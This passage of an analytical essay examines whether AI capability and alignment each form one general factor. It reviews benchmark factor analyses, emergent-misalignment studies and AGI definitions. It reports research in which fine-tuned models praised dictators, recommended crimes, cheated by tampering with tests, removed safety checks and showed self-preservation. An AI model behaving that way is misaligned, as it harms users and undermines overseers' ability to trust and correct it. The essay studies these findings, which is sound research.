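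The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, and on all five benchmarks it was from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Specialization could have caused the fall, but so could benchmarks becoming too easy. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, the differences between them become small and partly accidental, so its correlations with other benchmarks drop. Krakauer himself notes that such a benchmark is useless for factor analysis, and GSM8K and HumanEval were close to that point by late 2024.

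When he instead added models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share never fell below 90% and ended at 93%. This doesn't refute the decline, because every later sample still contained the weak early models, which keep the correlations high.

When DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, was added to the five-benchmark analysis, the weights that define the general factor rotated by 6.4 degrees. The old and new weights have a cosine of 0.994, where 1 would mean they were identical, so almost any pair of models would rank in the same order under both. Krakauer nonetheless suggests that the meaning of general intelligence in models changed with the weights.

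### Trade-offs that come from subtraction

Krakauer concludes that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. He removed the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24.

An average correlation close to −0.25 was inevitable. When all five benchmarks are on the same scale, with equal averages and spreads, the first component weights them almost equally (0.44 to 0.46). Removing it is therefore nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average from each of its five scores. After that subtraction, the five remainders add up to zero for every model, so their sum has no variance.

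The variance of a sum equals the variances of its parts plus the covariance of each part with each of the others. Five parts have 5 variances and 20 such covariances, since each pair counts twice. If every remainder has variance *v* and the average correlation between them is *r̄*, the average covariance is *r̄v*. Therefore

5*v* + 20*r̄v* = 0, so *r̄* = −5/20 = −0.25

For *k* benchmarks, the result is −1/(*k* − 1). We would expect a small difference, like that between −0.25 and Krakauer's −0.24, when the weights and variances are only nearly equal.

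If a model scores 80 on all five benchmarks and its developer raises only its science score to 90, its average rises to 82. The remainder after subtracting the average then goes from 0 to +8 for science and from 0 to −2 for each of the other four benchmarks. The model looks worse on those four even though its scores on them haven't changed.

If getting better at science really made models worse at school mathematics, the ordinary correlation between GPQA Diamond and GSM8K should be negative, at least among models of the same age. After Krakauer removed the first component, this pair had a correlation of −0.80, the lowest of any pair. But when he removed only the time trend, the correlation was +0.47.

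The individual pairs can still be informative if we compare them with −0.25 instead of zero. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at +0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53. With 19 models, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.2, so these are probably real groupings, which Krakauer calls reasoning and execution.

The two groups could equally be hard tests and easy tests. Models improved early on GSM8K and HumanEval and then neared the maximum score, while most of the improvement on MATH and GPQA Diamond came later. If we subtract the average trend from an early rise and a late rise, the remainders move in opposite directions, even if one ability produced both. Psychologists have long known that easy and hard tests of a single ability can form separate factors this way. Checking whether a very hard programming test correlates with HumanEval or with GPQA Diamond would help to decide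 between these explanations.

### Why models' scores might rise together

Epoch AI also found a dominant dimension in benchmark scores, and it combines 41 benchmarks into a single capability index. The index rates each benchmark's difficulty and gives a model more credit for doing well on harder ones. It can rank almost any two models only because its method assumes a single scale.

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, looked for what that scale leaves out. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and every major benchmark had a positive weight on it. A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks such as operating a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The analysis calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions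 of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

The analysis then describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because their customers want models that can do many things.

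Models' scores on different skills can be strongly correlated even if learning one skill never helps with another. Suppose one company spends $10 million on training data for each of five skills, a second spends $20 million on each, and a third spends $30 million on each. If every skill depends only on the money spent on it, the five scores will rise together across the three companies, producing a very strong general factor.

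Nobody raises a population of children like this. Theories of *g* in people appeal to things like overlapping mental processes or abilities that help each other grow, and either might have a counterpart in models. But models have further reasons to correlate:

- They learn from overlapping collections of text, so a subject that is well covered for one model is usually well covered for the rest.
- Nearly all use the transformer design and similar training methods, and differ greatly in size. A larger model trained on more data has an advantage on most tests.
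- Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and train their models to do well on all of them.
- Many of the smaller models are fine-tuned versions or mixtures of the same few originals.

Some of these explanations are compatible with a single underlying cause. Increasing a model's size, for example, might improve one general mechanism or thousands of separate ones. But when developers aim for high scores on the same tests, the scores can correlate even if the tests have no ability in common.

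Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming and similar work did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. If general capability predicted scores on it, that would be strong evidence against the contingent explanation. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, and because benchmarks on which the best models do badly get more attention than the rest.

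### What uneven performance shows

People often cite advanced models' strange failures as proof that the models have no general ability. Kelly and colleagues built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure such failures. It has 136 families of four closely related questions, and they gave each question to 18 models six times. The five best models scored 96–98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that requires 16 right answers in a row for each family.

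That fall is smaller than random errors would produce. A model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random will get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The five models did much better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version but models rarely failed on the other three. Models trained separately by different companies had the same weakness, which suggests that shared data and methods matter.

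Most of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, but people found other things harder. Among the questions that Kelly and colleagues first collected, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76%). On the final set, the models got 98% of the mathematical questions right and 83% of the visual ones. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. A question was included only if some model failed it, so the percentages mean little, but the reversal in order is still notable.

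None of this counts against a general factor among models, because a general factor depends on how models differ from each other, not on whether each one is equally good at everything. Subtracting 30 points from every model's vision score would make all the models look more uneven, but it wouldn't change the correlation between vision and mathematics. In Kelly and colleagues' results, the strict scores for mathematics, reasoning, spatial tasks and vision correlate at between 0.77 and 0.98 across the 18 models. Almost all the models are worse at vision than at mathematics, but those that are better at mathematics are usually better at vision too.

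The correlations are strong enough to rank most pairs of models without choosing how to weight the four categories. In 111 of the 153 pairs, one model does at least as well as the other in every category and better in at least one. If the categories were independent, we would expect about 19 such pairs. But among the top nine models, only 17 of the 36 pairs can be ranked this way. GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, beats Gemini 4 Carbon on vision but loses to it on mathematics. Some of these differences are too small to mean much, and *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) warns that leaderboard averages contain substantial measurement noise. Even so, a single scale works much better for comparing a weak model with a strong one than for comparing the leaders.

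Models' uneven performance shows that their general factor is not the same as the one in people. If psychologists pooled the scores of ordinary adults and leading models, mathematics and counting objects might well be negatively correlated, even if they were positively correlated within each group. A high overall score is therefore good evidence that a model will beat other models at a new task, but poor evidence that it can do everything a person equally good at mathematics could do.

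The results also cast doubt on a single cause of the correlated scores, but only when we compare one model with itself. Kelly and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answer the same questions with more and with less reasoning. With less, its strict mathematics score fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Mathematics and vision scores correlate at about 0.87 across the 18 models, but if one mechanism produced both, we would expect them to fall together. The amount of reasoning mostly affects mathematics, though some other shared cause, such as the model's size, could still affect both.

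## Whether good and bad conduct in AI models vary together

Models that score well on one capability benchmark usually score well on others. Honesty, refusing harmful requests and respecting limits might go together in the same way. Researchers can test this by comparing models, or by training a model to behave badly in one respect and checking whether it starts to do so in others. The training experiments have produced the best evidence that alignment is one property.

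### Bad conduct that spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, praising dictators and recommending crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of their work in January 2026. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of its answers to a wider set of 48 were.

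*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that two controls, fine-tuning on secure code and fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational material, did not have this effect. The educational code was nearly identical to the original code, but supplying it was helpful rather than harmful. What spreads therefore seems to depend on what the training answers imply about whoever gives them. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger, its other answers were misaligned only when the trigger was present.

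At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the finding to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about any of these subjects led it to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while fine-tuning on correct advice did not. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. For example, when a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

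Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a score for each, had the same effect when bad answers scored well. A score contains much less information than a complete bad answer, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the training strengthened something already in the model. The effect was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. If both bad and good conduct spread from one subject to others, they probably share a cause.

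### Adding and removing a direction

Other researchers have looked for this cause inside the models. As a model processes text, it represents each word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) took 50 questions, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer, and averaged a model's activations separately for each kind of answer. The difference between the two averages is a direction, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list.

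Suppose the list has only two numbers, and the averages are (5, 2) for misaligned answers and (2, 6) for aligned ones. The difference is (3, −4), which becomes (0.6, −0.8) when we shrink it to a length of 1. An activation of (4, 1) contains 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 units of this direction. To remove the direction, we subtract 1.6 × (0.6, −0.8), which leaves (3.04, 2.28). To steer the model towards misalignment, we add a multiple of (0.6, −0.8). Researchers make these changes while the model is writing and check whether its answers get better or worse.

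In 2025 Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a direction that worked across models. Wang and colleagues reported that adding it made an aligned model misaligned, and that removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second program that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected ten features, out of about 2.1 million in GPT-4o, that strongly controlled misalignment, and interpreted each by reading the passages that activated it most. The strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Its activity rose more in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one.

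Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character while learning to predict text. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate a character who would give bad advice, and such characters tend to have other vices too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models whose weights are public. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

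*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) provides further support from an experiment without fine-tuning. The researchers put eight harmful answers about finance or sport into a model's instructions. When they presented the answers as demonstrations of how to respond, about a third of the model's later answers were misaligned, compared with about 1% when they presented the same text as documents. We would expect this difference if harmful text affects a model's conduct only when the model takes on the character of the text's author.

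Nadaf tested whether the cause is present before fine-tuning. He had an ordinary model read the same answers twice, with instructions that described the speaker first as dangerously reckless and then as cautious. From the differences in the model's activations, he found a small set of directions that were largely shared across four unrelated subjects. When he removed these directions at every step of fine-tuning on bad data, 0% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the removal. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. When he added the shared directions to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

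However, removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data. The result is therefore consistent with narrow and broad misconduct having a common cause, but it does not show that developers could remove the broad misconduct without changing anything else.

Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned one small model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, by how much each contributed to misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. With random rankings, the chance of even one such head would be about one in a thousand. Replacing the top five heads with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial version, but only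 from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version. The test used nine questions. All three versions came from the same model, so other models may not share these components.

### How far the common cause extends

Together, these experiments are good evidence that some bad conduct in some models has a common cause. This is a weaker claim than saying that alignment has a single cause. Alcohol can impair a person's speech, balance and judgement together, and all three recover as it wears off. But they are still different abilities, and a sober person can be good at one and bad at another. Similarly, a villainous persona might make a model dishonest, cruel and reckless at the same time, even if honesty, kindness and caution are separate properties in models without that persona.

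Even if a model's malicious answers have a common cause, such as a villainous persona, that cause would not explain many other failures that people call misalignment. GPT-6 Astra's mistakes in counting eggs are misalignment under the task-reliability concept, and a recommendation system that makes people addicted may not have a persona at all.

Even within emergent misalignment, Soligo and colleagues found separate directions for specific kinds of misconduct as well as the general one. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, it recommended more illegal acts but did not make more factual errors. Steering it with a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control or to violate privacy, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

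The effect is less reliable than the early results suggested. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it with financial advice, and at first found that as few as 40 examples of good advice reversed it. But their good answers were much longer than their bad ones, and when they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They also found that some internal changes that others had linked to misalignment did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

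Even the educational control does not always produce less misalignment than the insecure-code training. In Nadaf's smaller model, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational control. This reverses the original result, though the rates are low enough that the difference may not mean much.

### Which behaviours change together

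Most experiments on emergent misalignment report one rate, the proportion of answers that a judge, usually another AI model, labels misaligned. A single rate cannot show whether different kinds of misconduct increase together. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of eight models on each of 13 datasets, for 104 combinations. They measured eight kinds of misconduct separately, using 3,202 test items that excluded the subject of the fine-tuning.

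They expressed each change as a fraction of how much worse the model could have become. If a model deceives 60% of the time before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, it has risen 20 points out of a possible 40, so the change is 0.5. The table shows the average change for five of the models.

| Model | Abusive content | Dangerous content | Deception | Help with weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
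| Ministral-3-14B | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.641 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.311 | 0.275 | 0.446 | 0.080 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.173 | 0.083 | 0.587 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.046 | 0.032 | 0.425 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Domingues and colleagues adjusted for differences between the datasets and found that one component accounted for 77.5% of the variance in the changes, with positive weights for all eight kinds of misconduct. This is a strong positive manifold, but part of it reflects how much fine-tuning changes each model overall. Ministral-3-14B changed a great deal on nearly every kind of misconduct and Qwen3.8-27B didn't change on any, perhaps because Qwen has an unusual design and the fine-tuning method applied to less of it. Including these two extreme models raises the correlations.

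Across the eight models' average results, the changes in deception and dangerous content correlate at about 0.54. Without Ministral-3-14B and Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation is about −0.1. Excluding those two models hardly affects the correlation between abusive content and hostility to humans, which is still about 0.97. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern suggests that various kinds of hostility vary together and that deception is partly separate.

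Gemma-4-31B is the clearest example. Before fine-tuning, it was deceptive in about 70% of the relevant tests. Fine-tuning raised that rate by about 12 percentage points, more than two fifths of the possible increase. On every other measure, the rise was less than a fifteenth of the possible increase. In percentage points, the rise in deception was nearly twice the next largest, which was in hostility to humans.

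A single rate still summarizes reasonably well how much a model has changed. The rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the average change across the eight kinds of misconduct. The rate is much less informative about which kinds changed. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, and in 68% of them the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the average rate on the eight questions was 0%, but discrimination had increased by 0.18.

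Wang and colleagues found something similar when they trained models to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. None of these models gave a misaligned answer on the main evaluation. But compared with models that had not learned to cheat, they were more likely to state answers they could not have found without tools they lacked, and to remove safety checks that slowed down their work. A company that used only the main evaluation would have missed these wider effects.

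Researchers can also try to improve one behaviour and see whether others improve. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Two methods of steering the fine-tuned model towards honesty raised that score to 79.4% and 74.6%, and reduced misaligned answers to 24.2% and 20.8%. Honesty and harmlessness were therefore connected, but making the model more honest than it was before fine-tuning did not eliminate its harmful answers.

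### Good traits with bad side effects

If alignment were one property, training a model to be better in one respect should never make it worse in another. Hunter and colleagues tested this with 24 traits, including cooperation, honesty, power-seeking and spite. They used four methods to strengthen one trait at a time in each of three models, then measured all the others. The other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the targeted trait.

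Some side effects were unwelcome. Fine-tuning models on examples of cooperation made them more willing to help with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations. It also made them more punitive, less agreeable and less caring towards the user. Training a model to claim that it was sentient made it more inclined to preserve itself.

Almost any fine-tuning made one of the three models, Qwen3.5-9B, refuse fewer harmful requests. Averaged over all the other trained traits, its willingness to help with such requests rose by 0.56. Part of the 0.84 for cooperation may therefore come from fine-tuning in general rather than from cooperation, because fine-tuning can undo some of the developer's safety training.

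Hunter and colleagues also did a factor analysis of 19 of the traits. Instead of one factor they found three, which together accounted for about half of the variance:

- narcissism, risk-taking, power-seeking and flattery
- agreeableness and care for the user, as opposed to punitiveness and spite
- honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics

All three factors appeared in all three models. But the analysis kept the factors uncorrelated, as Fleishman and colleagues' analysis of physical fitness did, so it could not have shown that they were aspects of one general factor. The researchers also first subtracted the average side effects of each method, which would remove a change common to all the traits. The groups are probably real, but we can't determine from this analysis how independent they are.

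### A general factor of alignment

Different kinds of good behaviour vary together more clearly in comparisons between finished models. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios designed so that behaving well has a downside. In one, a user with impressive credentials presses the model to withdraw a correct criticism of a business plan. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the models from 1 to 5 on 37 kinds of behaviour. Of the correlations between the 37 scores, 95.3% were positive, with an average of 0.54, and one component accounted for 60.2% of the variance.

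The exception was self-preservation, which had a weight of −0.113 on this component. Petrova and Burden suggest that it may be opposed to general alignment. But with 24 models, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction, so "unrelated" is a better description. Self-preservation was also unrelated to all three factors that Hunter and colleagues found.

More capable models scored higher on the general component, with a correlation of 0.72 among the 19 models that had a score on Epoch AI's capability index. We can estimate how much of the agreement between behaviours is due to capability. If capability is related to the behaviours only through the general component, and the average correlation between behaviours is *r*, each behaviour correlates with capability at about 0.72√*r*. Among models of equal capability, the average correlation between behaviours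 would then be

*r*(1 − 0.72²) / (1 − 0.72²*r*)

When *r* is 0.54, this is about 0.36. Models that behave well in one way would still tend to behave well in others, but one behaviour would predict another much less accurately.

As with capability scores, developers' training choices could explain the remaining correlation. Anthropic's models came first, second and fourth, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came third, perhaps because these companies train separately for each kind of good behaviour. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility. Using a single judge may also have raised the correlations, since a judge that favours a model's general manner may score it generously on everything. Human raters largely agreed with the judge's scores, but agreed much less with it about which faults a model had shown.

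*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared the scores of 26 chat models on safety benchmarks with a general capability score. Its two alignment benchmarks measured whether people, or an AI judge imitating them, liked a model's answers. These correlated with capability at 0.62 and 0.79, while capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average. A high score on these alignment benchmarks was therefore mostly another sign of a capable model.

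Petrova and Burden note, however, that Ren and colleagues found a negative correlation between capability and scores on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that test for power-seeking and unethical conduct. On a later benchmark, honesty did not correlate with general capability. So whether models seem to become more aligned as they become more capable depends on which tests we choose.

A useful summary should also predict how models will behave in new situations. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tested whether seven safety benchmarks predicted how harmfully models would behave after reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful exploits. Most did not. The best predictor was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. Models that did better on it tended to be less harmful after training in two of the environments, with correlations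 of −0.87 and −0.57. In a third environment the correlation was +0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance. Existing safety scores may summarize a model's present conduct well but still predict poorly how further training will change it.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers often say they want models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict on a single request, because refusing a dangerous request is harmless but unhelpful. It is less clear whether training a model for one makes it worse at the other in general.

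Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied this in reward models, programs that score possible answers so that developers can train a chatbot on the scores. They trained some models to prefer helpful answers, some to prefer harmless ones, and some to do both. The models trained for both goals often did worse than those trained for one. On average, they got right 62% of the harmlessness questions and 57% of the helpfulness questions that at least one single-goal model got right.

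This comparison is demanding because if two specialists have opposite preferences, at least one of them will get nearly every question right, while a reward model that adopted only one of those preferences would miss many. The results for individual neurons are more informative. Nearly half of the neurons important for helpfulness were also important for harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of these shared neurons from specialists into a reward model trained for both. Activity from a helpful specialist shifted the model's preferences in one direction, and activity from a harmless specialist shifted them in the opposite direction.

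Helpfulness and harmlessness can therefore depend on the same parts of a program even when increasing one reduces the other. Finding one mechanism behind several desirable behaviours does not show that they are one property, because the mechanism might not move them in the same direction. But these reward models were small and old-fashioned, and larger ones might keep the two goals separate.

Better training can reduce the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) presents a training method that improved both compared with other methods. But when the researchers changed the weight on each goal, more of one still usually meant less of the other. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) describes similar interference when developers add honesty as a third goal.

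The same two properties may therefore be positively correlated across models but negatively correlated within one. A well-funded company can make its model both more helpful and more harmless than a competitor's, but it may still have to give up some of one for the other when making final adjustments. Similarly, expert typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying.

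### Teams of well-behaved models

Everything so far concerns models working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) finds that a team of agents, models that carry out tasks autonomously, can act less safely than a single agent even when developers have trained every member to be aligned. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked for problems less often and were more likely to ignore them or leave them to others.

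Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. A bystander who does nothing in a crowd might have helped if alone, so a crowd's inaction doesn't show how kind its members are. For the same reason, a good score for one agent is weak evidence about how ten copies of it will behave when working together.

Putting one agent in charge of safety made the team safer, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. Neither required further training, so a team can become safer while its models stay the same. Letting the agents talk in a group or criticize each other's work did not reliably help.

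## Replacing the single term with a family of properties

If "general intelligence" and "alignment" each cover several distinct properties, we could name those properties and report them separately. Researchers have proposed lists for both terms, and American legislators have drafted one for superintelligence. How much we can learn from such a list depends partly on how its properties are related.

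### Two kinds of family

In sections 66 and 67 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein tells his readers to look at games instead of assuming that they all have something in common. Board games share some features with card games, but ball games lack some of those features and have others. He compares games to family members, who share build, eye colour, gait and temperament in various combinations. He also compares the concept to a thread that is strong because many fibres overlap, although no fibre runs its whole length.

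Numbers are another of Wittgenstein's examples. People extended the word "number" to new things because they resembled things already called numbers. In 1843 the mathematician William Rowan Hamilton invented quaternions, which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide. But with quaternions, *a* × *b* can differ from *b* × *a*. Their resemblance to ordinary numbers was a good reason to call them numbers, but not to expect that the order of multiplication wouldn't matter.

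The philosopher Richard Boyd described a tighter kind of family, the homeostatic property cluster, in which a mechanism keeps the properties together. Biological species are the usual example. Robins look, eat and sing alike because they share ancestors and breed with one another. No single trait is essential, so an albino robin is still a robin. The mechanism can consist of several processes, so a cluster does not need a single cause. If human abilities help each other develop, as mutualism holds, then human intelligence is a cluster of this kind.

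The family-resemblance and cluster accounts differ in what we can predict about new kinds of system. Biologists who find an unknown species with feathers expect it to lay eggs, because birds inherited both traits from the same ancestors. They wouldn't expect a feathered robot to lay eggs, because it doesn't share that ancestry. Suppose an AI system built without any human text turns out to be excellent at mathematics. If intelligence is only a family resemblance, we can't infer anything about the system's other abilities from this. On the cluster account, we should expect the other abilities too if the system has the mechanism that links them to mathematics in people or in current models.

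Emergent misalignment looks more like a cluster. If a villainous persona connects bad medical advice with praise for dictators, the connection should appear in models that have learned to imitate characters, but not in a chess program, which has no characters to imitate. If these kinds of misconduct merely resembled each other, we would have no reason to make either prediction.

### Ten abilities and a total

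*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It divides this into ten abilities adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. That theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Each of the ten abilities has a weight of 10%, so a system that can do everything on the list scores 100.

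| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

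Newer models have overtaken both of these, but the profiles still illustrate the point well. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, so a user who explained a preference one day had to explain it again the next. In people, this combination is a rare result of brain damage.

The theory behind the list groups abilities by how they correlate among people. On Boyd's account, we should trust those groups in AI only if the abilities occur together there for similar reasons. GPT-5's three best scores were for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to the vast amount of training data on these subjects. That suggests a different group in AI, made up of abilities in whatever people have written about at length.

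### How to average a zero

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could mislead. A system could score 90 and still be unable to store any memories, which would make it useless for many jobs. They therefore recommend reporting the profile as well as the total. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to repair the total instead. He objects that an ordinary average lets an excellent score in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. Other kinds of average are less forgiving. For scores of 90 and 10, the arithmetic mean is 50. The geometric mean, the square root of 90 × 10, is 30, and the harmonic mean, 2/(1/90 + 1/10), is 18. These all belong to one family, in which an exponent *p* controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses:

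M(*p*) = (the average of each score raised to the power *p*)^(1/*p*)

M(*p*) is the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Fourati averages M(*p*) over every *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7, and GPT-5 falls from 58 (his figure for the total) to 24.

The size of the fall depends heavily on how Fourati treats zeros. Any list containing a zero has a geometric mean of zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. If he had used 1% of full marks instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 36. He also imagines raising GPT-5's score for storing memories from 0 to 30%, which would add three points to the ordinary total but more than double his own measure, to about 55. A measure this sensitive to small differences near zero needs very accurate tests at the bottom of the scale.

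Fourati supports his lower scores by pointing out that GPT-5 got only 10–18% on a difficult set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because the percentage would have been higher if the designers had made the puzzles easier.

Whether one ability can make up for another depends on the task. A model that translates letters doesn't need to remember last week's letters, but a model that runs a business for a year must keep track of its commitments. It might manage this with written notes instead of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they become inefficient and unreliable over days or weeks. If that is right, the same workaround works for some tasks and fails for others, so no single exponent is correct for all of them.

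### Levels and profiles

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI that rate performance separately from generality. A "competent AGI" would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, while "expert" and "virtuoso" systems would reach the 90th and 99th percentiles. Separating the two avoids one fault of the linear picture, because Deep Blue can rank high on performance and low on generality. But the scheme has only two categories of generality, narrow and general.

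In 2025, the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel treated generality as a matter of degree and as one of four dimensions on which AI agents differ. The other three are autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings) and goal complexity. A driverless taxi, for example, has a lot of autonomy but little generality, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions may have a lot of generality but little autonomy.

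Google DeepMind's more recent framework gives no total at all. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing speech, text and movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

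In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) add problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the other faculties. They propose giving a system and adults with at least a secondary education the same tests under the same conditions. The system's profile would show the percentage of those adults it beat on each faculty. Good tests for several faculties, including attention and learning, did not yet exist, so they announced a public competition to build them.

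Percentiles give the faculties a common unit, but they are easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half the people in the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the people it beats at memory may not be the people it beats at reasoning. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, a system exactly at the median on each faculty would beat only 1 person in 11 on all ten. If the faculties were independent, it would beat 1 in 1,024. Even with the 0.5 correlation, only about 1 person in 11 would score above the median on all ten.

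The two lists of ten also differ, although both draw on research into human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed, which Burnell and colleagues measure separately because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues have headings for metacognition and social skills. Hendrycks and colleagues have no heading for metacognition and spread social skills across knowledge, vision and reasoning. Burnell and colleagues present their list as a practical starting point rather than the definitive account of cognition, and it is sensible to treat both lists this way.

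### Alignment with a qualifier

Burnell and colleagues leave alignment out of their ten faculties because it concerns what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. They think it needs its own tests. Jha and colleagues go further and recommend that researchers stop using the word "alignment" on its own when a more specific term is available. One term they suggest is "preference alignment", which applies to a system if it has states resembling preferences and these are desirable by some stated standard.

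Researchers could then test current models for preference alignment without claiming to have tested whether a future system would seize power. Critics could also say exactly what they reject. One might doubt that a chatbot has anything like preferences, while another might accept that it does but object to the standard used to judge them.

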